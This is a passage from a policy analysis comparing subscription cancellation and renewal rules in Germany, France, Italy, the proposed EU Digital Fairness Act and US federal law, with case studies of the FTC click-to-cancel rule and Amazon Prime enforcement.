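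A trader cannot tell customers from other visitors on an open website, so it must show the button to everyone there. In an app with user accounts, it can show the button only to those who have booked. The court did not examine whether the scooter company had done so.

The ruling leaves it slightly uncertain whether services must show the button during free trials. Someone on the video service's trial has not paid anything but, unlike the testers, has accepted a contract that will cost €120 unless they act. They probably have a right to the button during the trial, when they need it most. A service that waited until day 15 to show it would be taking a considerable legal risk.

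Customers who signed on paper can also use the button if the trader offers such contracts online at the time of cancellation. This includes gym members who signed at the front desk, but the DFA's button might not cover them.

### Hidden buttons and altered labels

Lower courts have mostly dealt with companies that had a button but made it hard to find or use. On the website of the pay-TV company Sky, visitors first had to click "Weitere Links einblenden" ("show more links") and then find the link "Kündigen" ("cancel") among many others. The appeal court OLG München (2025) held that an average consumer would not expect the link there and could not find it without considerable effort.

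The Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht (2025), Hamburg's appeal court, ruled against the energy company Vattenfall because customers needed four clicks to reach the confirmation page. The statute sets no maximum number of clicks, but it requires the first button to lead directly to that page. This requirement has proved easier to enforce than a phrase like "a few clicks".

LG München I's *Anforderungen an die Gestaltung einer Kündigungsschaltfläche* (2026) dealt with a website that had a cancellation button for people who were not logged in, but also told them they could cancel through their account. The regional court held in January 2026 that such a notice makes the website unlawful if, together with the page's overall design, it keeps an average consumer from looking for the cancellation button. Someone who had forgotten their password would then think they had to recover it before they could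 cancel.

Companies and consumer organisations have also disputed the wording of cancellation buttons. Sky later used the label "Abo beenden" ("End subscription") beside another button for "information on cancelling". Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, arguing that the label avoided both statutory words, "contract" and "cancel", and that customers would mistake the information button for the cancellation button. The complaint about the pair of buttons is stronger than the one about the label alone, because most people would understand "Abo beenden".

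In a case about magazine subscriptions, the defendant accepted the claim in November 2025, and OLG Bamberg (2025) ordered it to provide a single confirmation page with a button that says "jetzt kündigen" or something equally clear. The satellite internet company Starlink faced a broader complaint over an unclear order button, missing withdrawal information and the lack of any cancellation button, all covered by duties that had been in force for years. LG Karlsruhe (2026) upheld a default judgment against the company.

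### How many German websites had a button

The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2023), asked consumers to report problems with the new cancellation button and received 354 reports between September and December 2022. Its website checks are more useful for judging compliance because they did not depend on who chose to complain.

The federation wrote a script that found almost 3,000 sites selling subscriptions by searching for phrases such as "Jetzt Abo starten" ("Start subscription now"). The script then looked for a cancellation button on each home page and in areas directly reachable from it. vzbv's *Ein Jahr Kündigungsbutton* (2023) compares the two rounds.

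| Date of check | Sites in the sample | Share with a button |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2022 | 2,995 | 28% |
| 28 June 2023 | 2,946 | 42% |

The second round used the same list and the same script, so the rise probably reflects real changes. Even so, the script could not identify a button on 1,713 sites almost a year after the duty began.

The federation calls the buttons it found lawful, but its checks don't fully establish that. The script accepted labels such as "Mitgliedschaft beenden" ("End membership"), which a court might reject, and the published method includes no test of whether the second page worked. The script can also miss buttons. In 2022 staff checked by hand every site where it had found none, but in 2023 they checked only 50 such sites, so missed buttons could make the 42% slightly too low. The figures also give a small local gym the same weight as a national streaming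 service. They are good evidence that compliance started slowly, but they are more than three years old and therefore poor evidence of current compliance.

### France's cancellation procedure and renewal notice

Traders in France have had to offer online cancellation since 1 June 2023. Osborne Clarke's *EU Digital Fairness Act unpacked* (2025) identifies the rule as article L215-1-1 of the Consumer Code and calls it comparable to Germany's. People commonly call the French rule three-click cancellation, although the law sets out a sequence of steps and does not limit the number of clicks.

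The customer opens a function labelled "résilier votre contrat" ("cancel your contract") or something equally clear. They enter their details and the contract details, check a summary page where they can correct mistakes, and press a final button to notify the trader. The trader cannot make them create an account to cancel. It must confirm the cancellation in a form the customer can keep, and state when the contract ends.

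As in Germany, people who signed up offline can also use the procedure if the trader now sells online. A French company without the function risks an administrative fine of up to €75,000, but unlike the German rule, article L215-1-1 does not free the customer from an annual contract. Someone who wanted to leave the €120 plan after five months would still be bound for the year, whereas a German customer could claim back about €70.

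French law does more than German law about forgotten renewals. Under the Châtel law, now article L215-1, a trader must tell customers that they can decline the renewal of a fixed-term service contract. The notice is due between three months and one month before the last day on which the customer can decline, although ECC-Net describes the period as counting back from renewal. If the video service accepted cancellations until the last day of the year, it would have to notify customers between about day 290 and day 350. If it required a month's notice of cancellation, both dates would move a month earlier, and the customer would still have at least a month to decide.

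The trader must send the notice in a separate letter or email, so a line at the bottom of a newsletter is not enough, and must show the deadline in a visible box. If the trader sends no proper notice, the customer can cancel free of charge at any time after the renewal. The trader then has 30 days to refund the advance payment, minus the share for the time up to cancellation. A customer who cancelled on day 400 would recover about €113, after a deduction of about €7.

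The remedy works well because the customer only has to point out that the notice was missing, not prove that it would have changed their mind. A trader that sent the notice can easily produce a copy. But a customer who received the notice and ignored it owes the full €120, as they would under the DFA.

### Italy's 30-day reminder

Italian law requires a written reminder at least 30 days before renewal, according to ECC-Net. For the video service, the reminder is due by about day 350. It must make clear that the contract is about to renew and how the customer can stop it. If no reminder arrives, the customer can end the renewed contract without penalty.

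The deadline is simpler than the French one but protects customers less when a contract has a long notice period. If the video service required customers to cancel a month before the end of the year, a reminder sent on the last permitted day would arrive just as the time to cancel ran out.

The Italian remedy is also less precise about refunds than the French one. Leaving "without penalty" clearly means that the service cannot charge an exit fee or demand further payments, but the Italian rule does not specify whether the service must also refund the unused part of a €120 fee already paid. A customer would have a strong argument that it must, since a right to leave a prepaid contract is worth little if the trader keeps the whole payment.

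The reminder rule does not require a cancellation button. A customer who reads the message in time could still face a long cancellation process, which they would have to challenge under the general law on unfair practices.

### The same subscription under four sets of rules

The amounts below are what the customer would end up paying for that year, assuming that the German service's terms comply with the one-month limit and that the Italian service refunds unused time.

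| Situation | Germany | France | Italy | DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, after the customer ignored the end of the free trial | €120 | €120 | €120 | €0 |
| First year, customer leaves after five months because there is no cancellation button | €50 | €120 | €120 | Unclear |
| Second year, no reminder sent, customer acts on day 400 | €16 | €7 | €7 | Unclear |
| Second year, customer ignored a proper reminder and acts on day 400 | €16 | €120 | €120 | €120 |

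The DFA would add most by requiring active acceptance at the end of a free trial, which none of the three countries' rules on renewal and cancellation requires. Its renewal rule looks weaker than theirs. France and Italy specify when the reminder must be sent and what customers can do if it doesn't arrive, while Germany protects even customers who would not have read a reminder.

The German limit helps forgetful customers most, but it doesn't require traders to tell them they can cancel. Someone who does not check their bank statements could pay for years even though they could cancel at a month's notice. The French and Italian notices might reach that person. A country could have both rules, since a trader that has to let customers leave within a month would lose little by also telling them so.

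### What a button across the EU could expect

Germany's law introducing the cancellation button dates from August 2021, so traders had more than ten months to prepare, not much less than the 12 months the DFA would allow. Four months after the duty began, only 28% of the sites checked had a button. This suggests that most small traders may not be ready on the day the DFA's rules start to apply.

The low cost of waiting may be part of the reason. The Hamburg court ordered Vattenfall to pay the consumer organisation €262.72 plus interest, and the legal costs of a case it valued at €2,500. An injunction becomes expensive only if the company breaks it. Customers' right to leave at once if the button is missing should have been a stronger incentive, but it depends on them knowing about it, and few can know.

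Most of the sites that lacked a cancellation button in the German checks were probably too small for the Commission to pursue under the DFA, so national authorities would have to deal with them. These authorities could do much of the work with software. The German federation's script worked largely because the statute prescribes a label for the button and requires the button to be easy to access. If the DFA set one label for each language and required the button to be on a page that people can open without logging in, an authority could repeat such a check every month at little cost.

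A common rule should help most with traders who sell across borders, since ECC-Net finds that they often overlook the French and Italian reminder requirements. A Spanish company may not know about Italy's 30-day rule, but it would be unlikely to miss a regulation that also applies in Spain.

The DFA would need to settle the details that have been disputed in Germany. Section 312k of the German Civil Code does not implement any EU directive, so the decisions of the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) on apps, prepaid contracts and pause offers would not bind anyone interpreting the DFA. The scooter case, which depended partly on whether an app is a website, took more than three years to reach a final ruling. Parliament and Council could settle that question with one sentence in the definition of an online interface.

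## The American click-to-cancel rule and the law behind it

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) is the main American federal law on online subscriptions. It requires a trader to disclose all material terms clearly before taking the customer's payment details, to obtain express informed consent before charging, and to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. These duties apply to every online negative option, an offer in which the trader treats the customer's silence as agreement to be charged, such as an automatic renewal or a free trial that becomes a paid subscription.

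If the video service sold its €120 plan to Americans, it would have to explain the charge on day 15 and the yearly renewal before the customer entered a card number. It could then charge a customer who did nothing. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining negative option billing* that the American dispute has always been about what traders must disclose first and how hard they may make cancelling, not about whether silence may count as consent.

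Congress passed ROSCA after a Senate investigation into three companies, Affinion, Vertrue and Webloyalty, that signed people up to membership clubs just after they had bought something else online. The retailers handed over the card numbers, so shoppers could join a paid club without entering payment details. Rijo puts the revenue from this practice at more than $1 billion. ROSCA also banned retailers from handing over card numbers in this way.

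The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces federal consumer law, can go to court over a breach of ROSCA and seek civil penalties, an injunction and refunds. According to the FTC's *Negative Option Rule* (2024), the notice that contains the click-to-cancel rule and the reasons for it, ROSCA gives no guidance on what counts as a "simple" way to cancel, which makes borderline cases much harder to pursue. Even a trader that takes sign-ups online but cancellations only by phone can comply.

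### A 1973 rule for book clubs

The FTC had regulated negative options long before ROSCA, but its 1973 rule covers only prenotification plans for goods. In such a plan, a book club, for example, announces next month's book, then sends it and charges for it unless the member declines in time. The rule requires the club to explain its terms beforehand and to give members at least ten days to decline. It does not cover free trials or automatic renewals. The FTC estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 sellers were subject to it.

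In 2014 the agency considered extending the rule but decided to wait, because ROSCA was new and might be enough. Complaints about negative options and recurring subscriptions continued, and Rijo reports that they rose from 42 a day in 2021 to nearly 70 a day in 2024. Part of that rise may reflect the growing number of subscriptions.

### What the 2024 rule would have required

The FTC began work on a broader rule in 2019, proposed a text in April 2023 and adopted the final version in October 2024 by a vote of three to two. People called it the click-to-cancel rule, although cancellation was only one of its four parts. It covered negative options in any medium, so a gym that signed up members at the front desk would have had the same basic duties as a streaming service. The FTC estimated that the rule would affect 106,000 businesses.

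The rule banned traders from misrepresenting any material fact when selling a subscription, even a fact unrelated to the renewal. A company that lied about what its diet pills do would have broken the rule. Traders also had to state, right beside the place where the customer agreed, that charges would recur, how much they were, the deadline for stopping them and how to cancel.

Customers would have had to agree to the negative option separately from the rest of the purchase, for instance by ticking a box. The EU's order button rule requires agreement to pay but no separate agreement to the renewal. Traders would also have had to keep a record of each customer's consent for three years, unless their system made it technically impossible to buy without consenting.

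Cancelling had to be at least as easy as signing up, and possible through the same medium. NCTA, the cable industry's association, argued that customers often need to speak to someone before cancelling, for example because they may lose access to emergency services. The FTC replied that cancelling had to be comparable to signing up in time, effort and cost, but did not have to work in exactly the same way. If the video service signed people up in one minute, it would have struggled to defend its seven-click cancellation process.

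People who signed up by phone could have cancelled by phone. An answering machine would have been enough, as long as the trader acted promptly on the messages. The trader would have had to let people who signed up in person, such as the gym member who signed a paper form, cancel online or by phone.

A group of law professors said a seller could get around the standard by designing a complicated sign-up process to justify an equally complicated cancellation process, then quietly simplifying the sign-up. The FTC answered that this would already break the rule. The DFA's blacklist avoids the problem by comparing a cancellation process with what is reasonably necessary.

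### Retention offers and annual reminders

The 2023 draft would have made traders ask cancelling customers whether they wanted to hear an offer before presenting one. Consumers had described long sales pitches, including one of nearly half an hour that ended when the agent hung up. Business groups answered that some customers want a lower price and others may not realise they will lose their data. They added that an extra question could make cancelling take longer.

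The Federal Trade Commission dropped the provision because it had not found the right balance, but warned that a cancellation process could still be unlawful if offers kept it from being simple. Under that approach, the video service's half-price offer might have been acceptable by itself. Germany's Federal Court of Justice was stricter, ruling that gym members must be able to cancel without distraction.

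The draft also required an annual reminder for subscriptions to anything other than physical goods. Of the 32 comments on this duty, only three asked the FTC to abandon it. Others thought it too weak, since someone on a monthly plan could pay 12 times before the first reminder. The draft did not specify how long before a charge the reminder had to arrive.

The FTC also removed this duty, saying that it needed more information and that a yearly reminder limited to non-physical goods might not do enough. It left open returning to both subjects in a later proposal.

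### Why silence after a free trial remained enough

The FTC had also asked whether traders should have to obtain consent again at the end of a free trial, as Article 20 of the DFA would require. State attorneys general and the law professors said traders should. The professors also wanted the duty to cover trials with a nominal fee, which would have avoided the gap that Busch sees in the DFA. They argued that when Congress passed ROSCA, it had apparently accepted that consumers expect a chance to refuse a membership when its trial ends.

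Sellers and trade groups replied that clear information at sign-up was enough. The FTC agreed, although it called taking advantage of people's forgetfulness "extremely troubling". It reasoned that clear disclosure makes deception less likely and the harm easier to avoid, because a consumer who dislikes the terms can refuse the trial.

This reasoning partly reflects the limits of the FTC's powers. Its rules must target unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Under that test, the agency would have to explain why someone who had read the terms could not have avoided the harm by setting a phone reminder. The European Parliament and the Council do not have to meet this test to adopt the DFA, so they can require traders to ask again without explaining this.

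The argument is a weak account of how people behave. In its own economic analysis, the FTC cites research suggesting that people forget and also forget that they tend to forget, and it concedes that what customers learn from a disclosure may not last. Someone who feels sure at sign-up that they will remember to cancel has no reason to refuse the trial.

### The FTC's estimates of costs and benefits

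The FTC estimated that over ten years the rule would bring benefits with a present value of $6.1 billion to $49.3 billion, and costs of $101 million to $826 million. The table shows the yearly equivalents, including a second estimate of the benefits that assumes more traders already offered online cancellation.

| Yearly estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits, main estimate | $683 million | $5.5 billion |
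| Benefits, second estimate | $263 million | $5.0 billion |
| Costs | $11 million | $92 million |

The low estimate of the benefits counts only the time saved when cancelling. The FTC assumed that Americans hold about a billion subscriptions and cancel 362 million of them a year, and it valued their time at $25.81 an hour. Cancelling online instead of by phone would save a customer a little over five minutes, worth just over $2. The agency did not quantify the value of clearer disclosures.

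The upper estimates deserve little weight. To reach them, the FTC treated gym memberships as typical of subscriptions sold in person and assumed that all 14.6 million yearly cancellations went as badly as the worst cases in the comments. It assumed each customer spent four hours on four attempts and paid three unwanted monthly fees of $70, for a loss of about $313. These cancellations account for roughly 86% of the main upper estimate for the first year.

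The main lower estimate also relies on a questionable assumption, that two thirds of the cancellations not involving in-person sign-ups came from people who had subscribed online but had to cancel by phone. The FTC took that share from 54 of its own resolved cases, which tend to involve the worst companies. For the second estimate, it used an experiment by the researcher Sinders, who took out 16 online subscriptions in 2022 and had to phone to cancel only three.

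Even the lowest benefit estimate, $263 million a year, is nearly three times the highest cost estimate. NCTA estimated a much higher cost, $12 million to $25 million for each major cable operator, but that was for the draft rule that included the reminders and limits on offers. The FTC's conclusion that the rule was worth its cost therefore looks reasonable, although the larger benefit estimates do not.

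### How the appeals court struck the rule down

Trade associations and businesses challenged the rule in four federal appeals courts, and a random draw sent all the cases to the Eighth Circuit. The rule's ban on misrepresentation had applied since January 2025. Traders had until 14 July to comply with the duties on disclosure, consent and cancellation, but on 8 July the court struck down the whole rule.

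The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's decision in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* is based on section 22 of the FTC Act. This section requires the FTC to publish a preliminary regulatory analysis when it proposes to amend a rule. The analysis compares the proposal's costs and benefits with those of reasonable alternatives. The agency can skip it if it estimates that the amendment will affect the national economy by less than $100 million a year.

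In April 2023 the FTC estimated that its proposal would stay below this threshold, because most sellers already had some form of disclosure and cancellation process. It therefore published no preliminary analysis. Trade groups disputed the estimate, and administrative law judge Carol Fox Foelak held hearings on it in early 2024.

In April 2024 Foelak concluded that the rule's cost would exceed the $100 million threshold. With 106,000 businesses affected, it would do so unless each needed fewer than 23 hours of professional help at the lowest hourly rates, or about $940 worth. She found that unrealistic. She also noted that the widespread abuses the FTC described could not exist if almost every business already complied.

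The FTC accepted this finding but published only a final regulatory analysis, together with the finished rule. It could have first published the proposal again with the missing analysis and invited comments.

The FTC argued in court that the law did not require a preliminary analysis at such a late stage, but the judges disagreed. Section 22 requires the FTC to issue one whenever it proposes a rule above the threshold, even if its first estimate was low. The final analysis must also respond to public comments on the preliminary one, so the FTC cannot complete it properly without issuing a preliminary analysis first.

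The FTC then argued that its mistake was harmless because its lowest estimate of the benefits was seven times its highest estimate of the costs, so a better analysis would not have changed the result. The court answered that businesses had lost the chance to argue for less burdensome alternatives. Foelak's hearings had covered the cost of the proposal but not of alternatives, and the final analysis discussed alternatives only briefly. Because the FTC had adopted the rule by a one-vote margin, the judges thought that further comments might have made a difference.

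This is the most debatable part of the ruling. Businesses had already persuaded the FTC to drop the reminders and the limits on retention offers, which they considered the two most expensive parts, so the agency had clearly taken their objections seriously. But with a proper analysis, some industries might have shown that they caused few problems and won an exemption. The court also worried that an agency could avoid public scrutiny in future by starting with an unrealistically low estimate.

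The rule contained a clause meant to preserve the rest if a court struck down one part, but the court struck down the whole rule because the missing analysis affected every part. The judges called the "procedural deficiencies" of the FTC's process "fatal". They did not decide whether the FTC may require easy cancellation, and they said that they "certainly do not endorse" unfair subscription practices.

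### Federal law since the ruling

The decision left ROSCA, the 1973 rule and state laws in force, according to Mayer Brown's *Click-to-Cancelled! Eighth Circuit Vacates Federal Trade Commission’s Revised Negative Option Rule* (2025). Federal law therefore still requires online traders to provide a simple way to cancel, but cancelling does not have to be as easy as signing up.

The FTC could impose the same duties again by following the full procedure, which requires it to publish a proposal with a preliminary analysis, take comments, hold a hearing if anyone asks for one, and issue a final rule with its own analysis. The last attempt took five years from the first notice to the final vote.

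A new rule could also fail on objections that the court left undecided. The challengers had argued that the rule's duties were too general and that the FTC had not shown that abuses were prevalent across the economy. Melissa Holyoak, one of the two commissioners who voted against the rule, had made similar points. The other, Andrew Ferguson, had become the FTC's chairman by the time of the ruling. The judges did, however, describe the FTC as trying to bring broad standards into a narrower rule-making power. A rule limited to industries with many documented complaints would be easier to defend.

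Congress could avoid these problems by adding a cancellation standard to ROSCA. A statute needs no preliminary regulatory analysis, and legislators do not have to prove that a practice is prevalent before banning it. They could also require consent at the end of a free trial without asking whether customers could reasonably have avoided the charge.

Meanwhile, the FTC can bring individual cases, as it did against Amazon over Prime. Rijo reports that in January 2026 the FTC accused JustAnswer, a website where people pay to ask experts questions, of advertising access for $1 to $5 while charging monthly fees of up to $125. It also alleged that the company had placed the subscription fee between the card fields and the confirmation button, in smaller type than the surrounding text. ROSCA's disclosure duty already addresses conduct like this. The loss of the 2024 rule matters more in disputes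 about cancellation, where the FTC has to argue about what counts as a simple way to cancel.

Cities can also act without waiting for federal action. Bode reported in *click to cancel* that New York City adopted click-to-cancel rules in July 2026.

### The €120 subscription under American federal law

The table compares what would follow under ROSCA, under the rule the court struck down, and under the DFA if the video service explained its terms clearly and obtained proper consent at the start. It leaves out state law, which can be stricter.

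| Situation | ROSCA | FTC's 2024 rule | DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer ignores the end of a free trial | Owes €120 | Owes €120 | Owes nothing |
| Customer ignores the end of a €1 trial | Owes €120 | Owes €120 | Owes €120 |
| Service sends no reminder before renewal | Lawful | Lawful | Breach |
| Customer signed up online but can cancel only by phone | Lawful if the call is simple | Breach | Breach |

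Under ROSCA, a customer's agreement at sign-up also covers later charges, whether they come on day 15 or day 380. Europe's news publishers think consent should work in much the same way.

A customer who cancelled an annual subscription in month five would probably get no money back, as under an ordinary annual contract in Europe. In the FTC's example, a customer who cancels a one-year software licence that renews automatically still owes the whole first year.

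If the video service had hidden the €120, it would have broken ROSCA, and the FTC could ask a court to order refunds. But the FTC decides whether to bring a case, and it is unlikely to do so for one customer. A German customer who finds no cancellation button can end the contract at once, without waiting for an authority to act.

Card companies require some of the warnings that federal law does not. Since April 2020, Visa has required merchants with free trials or introductory offers to send a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge. For the 14-day trial, that deadline would fall on day 8. Mastercard requires a similar message three to seven days before the charge. The customer's bank statement must also show that the payment follows a trial.

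Visa's rules cover €1 trials as well as free ones, so they apply to the customers Article 20 would leave out. They still let the video service charge someone who never opens the message.

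## Amazon Prime before European and American regulators

Regulators in Europe and the US both pursued Amazon over Prime, its subscription for fast delivery, films, music and other benefits. In 2022 European authorities persuaded the company to shorten its cancellation process, and it paid nothing. The US FTC sued, and in 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion.

### The path out of Prime in 2020

In October and November 2020, staff at the government-funded Norwegian Consumer Council cancelled Prime on an iPhone and documented the process in *You Can Log Out, but You Can Never Leave* (2021). They found only minor differences when they repeated it on other phones and computers, and in both the EU and the US.

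Joining took two clicks. To cancel, a logged-in customer opened the main menu, chose "Account" and then "Prime membership", found a small "Manage membership" link and pressed "End membership". On each of the next three pages, the customer had to scroll past warnings about lost benefits to find the right button, labelled first "Cancel My Benefits", then "Continue to Cancel" and finally "End Now". The council said the whole process took at least seven clicks. The route it illustrated on a phone took eight, including the one to open the menu.

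Clicking one of the warnings took customers to a different page, and they had to restart the cancellation. Along the way, Amazon suggested switching to annual payments, pausing the membership or getting a reminder later. On the last page, the "End Now" button gave a refund for the unused period, while the button beside it ended the membership at the next billing date without a refund. Amazon then sent an email with a button that restored the membership in one click. Amazon also offered a reminder before each renewal, but customers had to switch it on.

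An Amazon spokesperson told Fortune (2021) that the pages gave "a full view of the benefits and services members are canceling". Customers do need some of this information, since Prime covers several services and people may forget one they use. But in the first warning, Amazon said only that "items tied to your Prime membership" would be affected, without naming them, and later pages repeated the warning about unclaimed offers. The council also found it much easier to cancel a subscription to Prime Video alone, so Amazon knew how to build a shorter process.

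### Europe's two-click agreement

On 14 January 2021, consumer groups in Europe and the US filed coordinated complaints. The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue, which took part, counts 17 groups, while the Norwegian council counts 16. The European Commission and national consumer authorities opened a joint action in April 2021.

The Norwegian Consumer Council based its complaint on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD). It argued that Amazon had left out information customers needed to cancel, which Article 7 treats as misleading, and had put up disproportionate barriers to leaving, which Article 9(d) covers. The directive does not limit the number of pages or clicks in a cancellation process, so the complaint depended on the overall effect of the design.

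Amazon began changing the cancellation process during the talks, first by labelling the cancel button more clearly and shortening the explanations. On 1 July 2022 it committed to letting customers in the EU and European Economic Area cancel Prime in two clicks, through a prominent button, on all its EU websites and every type of device. The European Commission said in *Consumer protection* (2022) that the change was necessary to comply with the UCPD and that monitoring would continue.

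The drop from seven clicks to two is smaller than it looks, because the two counts start from different pages. TechRadar's *Cancelling Amazon Prime is now easier, but only in Europe* says customers first go to their Prime account, then read a short text and press "End membership now". From the Prime membership page, the old phone route took five clicks. Cutting five clicks to two and removing most of the warnings was still a considerable improvement.

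Amazon paid no fine, and the Commission announced no refunds for people who had given up on cancelling. In the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Amazon makes it easier to cancel Prime* (2022), Finn Myrstad, the council's digital policy director, said that a promise was not enough and that a fine would have deterred other companies too. The council cites a Business Insider report that Amazon's design had reduced cancellations by 14%. Some customers may have decided to stay after reading about the benefits, so the figure doesn't show how many stayed against their will.

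The agreement also did not cover the sign-up process. The complaints were about cancellation, and the Commission's announcement contains no commitment on how Amazon sold Prime or its 30-day free trial.

### What the FTC alleged

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 21 June 2023, accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people in Prime without their consent and then making it hard for them to cancel. Prime cost $139 a year or $14.99 a month and brought in $25 billion a year in fees.

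Most of the alleged enrolment practices took place at checkout. Shoppers without Prime had their purchase interrupted by a page with a large orange button that mentioned free shipping or a free trial. Pressing it started a Prime trial, which became a paid subscription unless they cancelled. To decline, they had to click a less noticeable blue link worded as a refusal of free shipping. On phones, Amazon often put the price and renewal terms at the bottom of the page, where shoppers saw them only if they scrolled down. The FTC also alleged that some buttons for completing a purchase did not make clear that the shopper was also joining Prime.

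Amazon internally called its cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. According to Quartz, the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options in the process, which Amazon used from 2016 to April 2023. The FTC's count differs slightly from the Norwegian one, probably because the two counts started at different points or were made on different devices.

Amazon replaced its Iliad cancellation process for at least some customers shortly before the FTC sued. According to MediaPost, the FTC said cancelling still took five clicks on a computer and six on a phone. By then, European customers had been able to cancel in two clicks for almost a year.

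The FTC also alleged that executives knew about the problem and slowed or rejected improvements because these changes would cost Amazon money. Its *Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes an employee who told Jamil Ghani, a Prime vice president, that Amazon was "ignoring the simple and obvious lack of information but applauding a business gain". A plaintiff picks the most damaging messages, so this quotation is weak evidence of what most people at the company thought, but it does show that at least one employee had raised the matter with a senior manager.

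### Amazon's defence and the court's rulings

In its motion to dismiss, Amazon (2023) argued that the FTC's "dark patterns" theory was unconstitutionally vague, that existing law gave companies no fair notice of what it prohibited, and that civil penalties were therefore unavailable. The argument about notice had some merit for cancellation, since ROSCA requires a "simple" method but does not define it.

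Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington refused to dismiss the case in his *Order Denying Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2024). On 17 September 2025, days before the trial, he ruled without a jury that ROSCA applied to Prime and that Amazon had broken it by taking customers' billing details before disclosing all the material terms. He also rejected the vagueness defence, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025).

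ROSCA requires a trader to disclose a subscription's terms before obtaining the customer's billing information. Amazon argued that it disclosed Prime's terms at the same moment as it obtained consent to use the customer's card for Prime. That is a sensible way to describe a shop where people enter their card to buy a book and then see a subscription offer, but by then the shop already has their billing information. Chun wrote that "no reasonable jury could find in favor of Amazon" on this point, as Courthouse News reports.

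The jury still had to decide whether Iliad was a simple way to cancel and whether customers had given informed consent to join. It began hearing the case on 22 September. Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm, reports that the trial was due to last 30 days, but the parties settled on 25 September, before the jury decided either question.

### The $2.5 billion settlement

The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, divides Amazon's $2.5 billion payment into a $1 billion civil penalty and a $1.5 billion refund fund. Amazon had to pay half the penalty within 14 days and has until March 2027 to pay the rest. The FTC calls this the largest civil penalty ever in a case over an FTC rule violation. The $2.5 billion equals only about five weeks of Prime fees at the rate in the 2023 complaint.

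Amazon and two executives, Ghani and Neil Lindsay, "neither admit nor deny" the FTC's allegations, except where the order specifically states otherwise. The order's findings include Chun's ruling on billing details, so a court has found that Amazon broke the law on that point. The claims about Iliad and about tricking people into joining remain allegations. Amazon gave up the right to appeal against the order and must follow it for ten years. The two executives pay nothing but must follow it for three years.

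Most of the detailed design requirements concern sign-up. Amazon must:

- provide a clear button for declining Prime, which cannot be worded as a refusal of free shipping
- mention Prime in the wording customers press to join
- show the price and the automatic renewal on every sign-up page
- disclose all material terms before taking billing details
- remove a "double-stacked" sign-up button.

Amazon must provide a cancellation method that is not "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming" and that uses the same medium the customer used to join. This wording is a little more precise than "simple", but the order does not limit the number of clicks, ban retention offers or require renewal reminders. An independent supervisor checks the refunds but not the design. The FTC can monitor the design because Amazon must keep a copy of every sign-up and cancellation screen for five years.

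Amazon responded that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion*). This is hard to reconcile with Chun's ruling eight days earlier, though Amazon had disputed its reading of ROSCA. Amazon also said that the order largely matched the sign-up and cancellation process it had used for several years, according to California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims*. If so, customers will notice few changes, and the order's main effect on the design is to stop Amazon from returning to the earlier version.

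### Refunds in 2025 and 2026

Amazon first made automatic payments to people who had joined through one of the disputed sign-up pages between June 2019 and June 2025 and had used at most three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. Axios' *Amazon is sending out Amazon Prime FTC settlement refunds. What to know* (2025) reports that these payments were due to finish by 24 December 2025. From January 2026, customers who had used up to ten benefits could file a claim stating that they had joined by accident or had tried and failed to cancel.

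Each payment covered the customer's Prime fees up to $51. Someone who unknowingly paid $14.99 a month for two years lost about $360, roughly seven times that maximum, so the FTC was too generous in describing the fund as "full relief" for an estimated 35 million people.

By September 2026 Amazon had issued more than $845 million in refunds, according to the FTC. Each payment was capped at $51, so there were at least 16 million of them. The original order required Amazon to keep adding groups of customers until it had paid out $1 billion, and then let it take back whatever was left in the fund. The refunds could therefore have cost Amazon $500 million less than the headline figure.

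The FTC (2026) announced additional payments on 17 September, after the court approved a revised order. Customers who used up to 20 benefits in a year now qualify, and all remaining payments are automatic. The maximum has risen to $200, but the extra $149 is not guaranteed, according to Lake's *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers*. Customers will get it only if they accepted an earlier refund and the total accepted by February 2027 falls short of a threshold. These final payments would begin by April 2027.

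Automatic payment suits this kind of case much better than a claims process. People who overlooked a subscription for years are unlikely to notice a claim form, and may not remember whether they meant to join. They can still miss an automatic payment, which expires if they don't accept it within 60 days.

### Europe's faster fix and America's refunds

| | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Talks with the Commission and national authorities | Lawsuit, settled during the trial |
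| Time to outcome | 15 months from the start of the joint action | 27 months from the FTC's complaint |
| Legal basis | UCPD | ROSCA and the FTC Act |
| Practices covered | Cancellation | Sign-up and cancellation |
| Penalty | None | $1 billion |
| Refunds | None announced | Fund of $1.5 billion |
| Cancellation standard | Two clicks and a prominent button | Easy, and through the same medium as sign-up |

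Europe was faster partly because Amazon chose to cooperate. If it had refused, national authorities would have had to bring their own cases. The American figure also leaves out the years before the lawsuit. The US settlement came four years and eight months after the consumer groups' complaints in January 2021, although Amazon had replaced Iliad by the middle of that period.

The European result was better for people who wanted to leave Prime, because it came sooner and anyone can check whether cancelling takes two clicks. Only the American case brought any money to people who had already paid for months they did not want. The prospect of a $1 billion penalty should also worry other companies far more than having to redesign a page.

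The Norwegian Consumer Council presents the American settlement as a success for the 2021 complaints. Those complaints may well have drawn the FTC's attention to Prime's cancellation process, but the only breach the court established concerned billing details at sign-up, which the Norwegian investigation had not examined.

Neither case produced a ruling on whether a company may make customers click through several pages of warnings to cancel. European authorities accepted a promise from Amazon, and the American jury never reached a verdict. Another company could still argue that a similar process is lawful.

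### Which disputes the Digital Fairness Act would settle

The DFA would replace some of these arguments with a fixed duty. Others would depend on how an authority or court applied the blacklist and the general ban on manipulative interfaces.

| Practice in the Prime cases | Relevant DFA rule | What would still need judgment |
|---|---|---|
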